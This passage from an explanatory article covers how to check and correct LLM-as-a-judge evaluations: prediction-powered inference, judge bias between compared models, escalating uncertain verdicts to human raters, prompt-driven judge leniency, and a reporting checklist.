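|---|---|
| Error-rate correction | ±5.2 points |
| Human labels alone | ±4.6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±4.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | ±3.4 points |

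The correction does worst because it uses the human labels only to measure the judge's errors, not to estimate the rate directly. The tuned method is as precise as using about 355 human labels without a judge, which usefully reduces the labeling needed but is far from replacing the raters.

Prediction-powered inference depends on the human-labelled sample resembling the rest of the material. If the researchers had deliberately labelled 100 harmful and 100 harmless replies, the judge would flag 100, as many as the people did, so the method would leave the estimate at 20%. The error-rate correction would still give 12.5%, because the judge's accuracy on each class doesn't depend on the mix of classes in the sample. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) deals with another departure from random sampling, in which earlier votes determine which models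 people compare next.

### Comparing two models

A judge's error rates can be measured once and used for every model only if the judge makes the same errors on all of them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on exam questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. The judge, Mistral Large, could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones but did better with Qwen's.

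The judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind Qwen. Correcting them with one shared set of error rates increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind with an interval that excluded zero. Prediction-powered inference with separate human labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, by 14.9 points, but its interval just missed the true value. In maths, where the judge was more accurate and less biased between the models, the shared correction still gave Qwen an 8.9-point lead when the models were practically equal.

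Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each model and weakening the claim when they are low or differ between models. Switching to whichever method gives the most favorable estimate does not solve the problem.

High agreement doesn't make a significance test on raw judge scores safe either. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found in simulations that, for many agreement measures on numerical scores, false positives were most likely when agreement was "almost perfect", probably because a judge with little random error makes even a tiny consistent bias look significant. Arawjo adapted common tests to use prediction-powered inference and advises using this method only when the squared correlation between judge and human labels is at least 0.4. The judge in the harmful-reply example, which is right 90% of the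 time on each class, only just qualifies at 0.44.

### Sending uncertain items to people

Corrections improve averages, but they don't show which individual verdicts are wrong. Selective judging addresses this by accepting a verdict only when the judge is confident enough. *Trust or Escalate* (2025) sets the confidence cut-off using pairs that people have already compared. It starts with a very high cut-off and calculates an upper limit on how often the accepted verdicts disagree with the human majority. It then lowers the cut-off until that limit reaches the permitted rate.

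A judge's stated confidence is a poor guide to how often people agree with it. On general chat answers, GPT-4 Turbo's probabilities differed from its actual rate of agreement with people by about 22 percentage points on average. Simulating several annotators reduced this gap to about 10 points. The judge gave its probabilities several times, each time after seeing a few examples labelled by a different person, and the results were averaged.

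Raising the target for agreement left more items unjudged. Three models used in sequence, from cheapest to most expensive, judged 96% of pairs of summaries at a target of 70% agreement, 78% at 80%, 56% at 90% and 29% at 95%. These models were from 2024 or earlier, and better ones would probably judge more pairs. People can label the remaining pairs. If a researcher drops them instead, the results describe only the pairs on which the judge was confident.

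The guarantee applies only to the average over accepted items, and only when those items resemble the calibration pairs. A judge can still make confident mistakes, and different judges often make the same ones, so people should also check a random sample of the accepted verdicts.

### When to repeat the check

Changing the prompt can change a judge's errors without changing its accuracy. The October 2026 study *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* compared 60 judge designs, combining ten models, three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort. Each judge saw 600 difficult questions with their verified answers and decided whether Gemini 3.1 Pro had answered each one correctly.

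Accuracy ranged only from 92.7% to 98.3%. But with the shortest prompt, 81.3% of the errors were wrong answers that the judge passed, compared with 52.4% for the longest. The study calls this share leniency. A judge that is right 96.5% of the time, the average for all the designs, would make 21 errors on 600 answers. With the shortest prompt, about 17 of these would be false passes and 4 would be false failures, which would raise the measured score by about two points. With the longest prompt, the errors would nearly cancel out.

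The choice of model affected leniency even more, while reasoning effort had almost no effect. The accuracy figures may be too high, because the majority verdict served as the reference label wherever at least 90% of the designs agreed. An error that nearly all the judges shared would therefore count as correct.

Anyone who changes the judge model, its prompt or the rubric should repeat the check, even if the new judge looks just as accurate. If only the model or prompt has changed, this takes little work, because the new judge can label the items that people have already rated. A changed rubric may require new human labels. A new domain, language, kind of answer or model to evaluate also requires them, because the judge may make different errors on the new answers.

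### Checklist for an agreement claim

- Name the use, and check that the evidence is of the right kind: single verdicts, a ranking or the size of a difference.
- State who the raters were, how many rated each item and whether they could see the judge's verdicts.
- Compare the judge with people on equal terms, against the same items and the same reference label.
- Name the statistic, and give the treatment of ties and the share of each verdict.
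- Report the number of items and an interval for each domain and hard subset.
- Count false passes and false failures separately, and for each model in a comparison.
- Say whether the results are raw or corrected, and whether the interval includes the uncertainty in the judge's error rates.
- Give the judge's exact version and prompt, the date of the check, and whether the test items also shaped the prompt.
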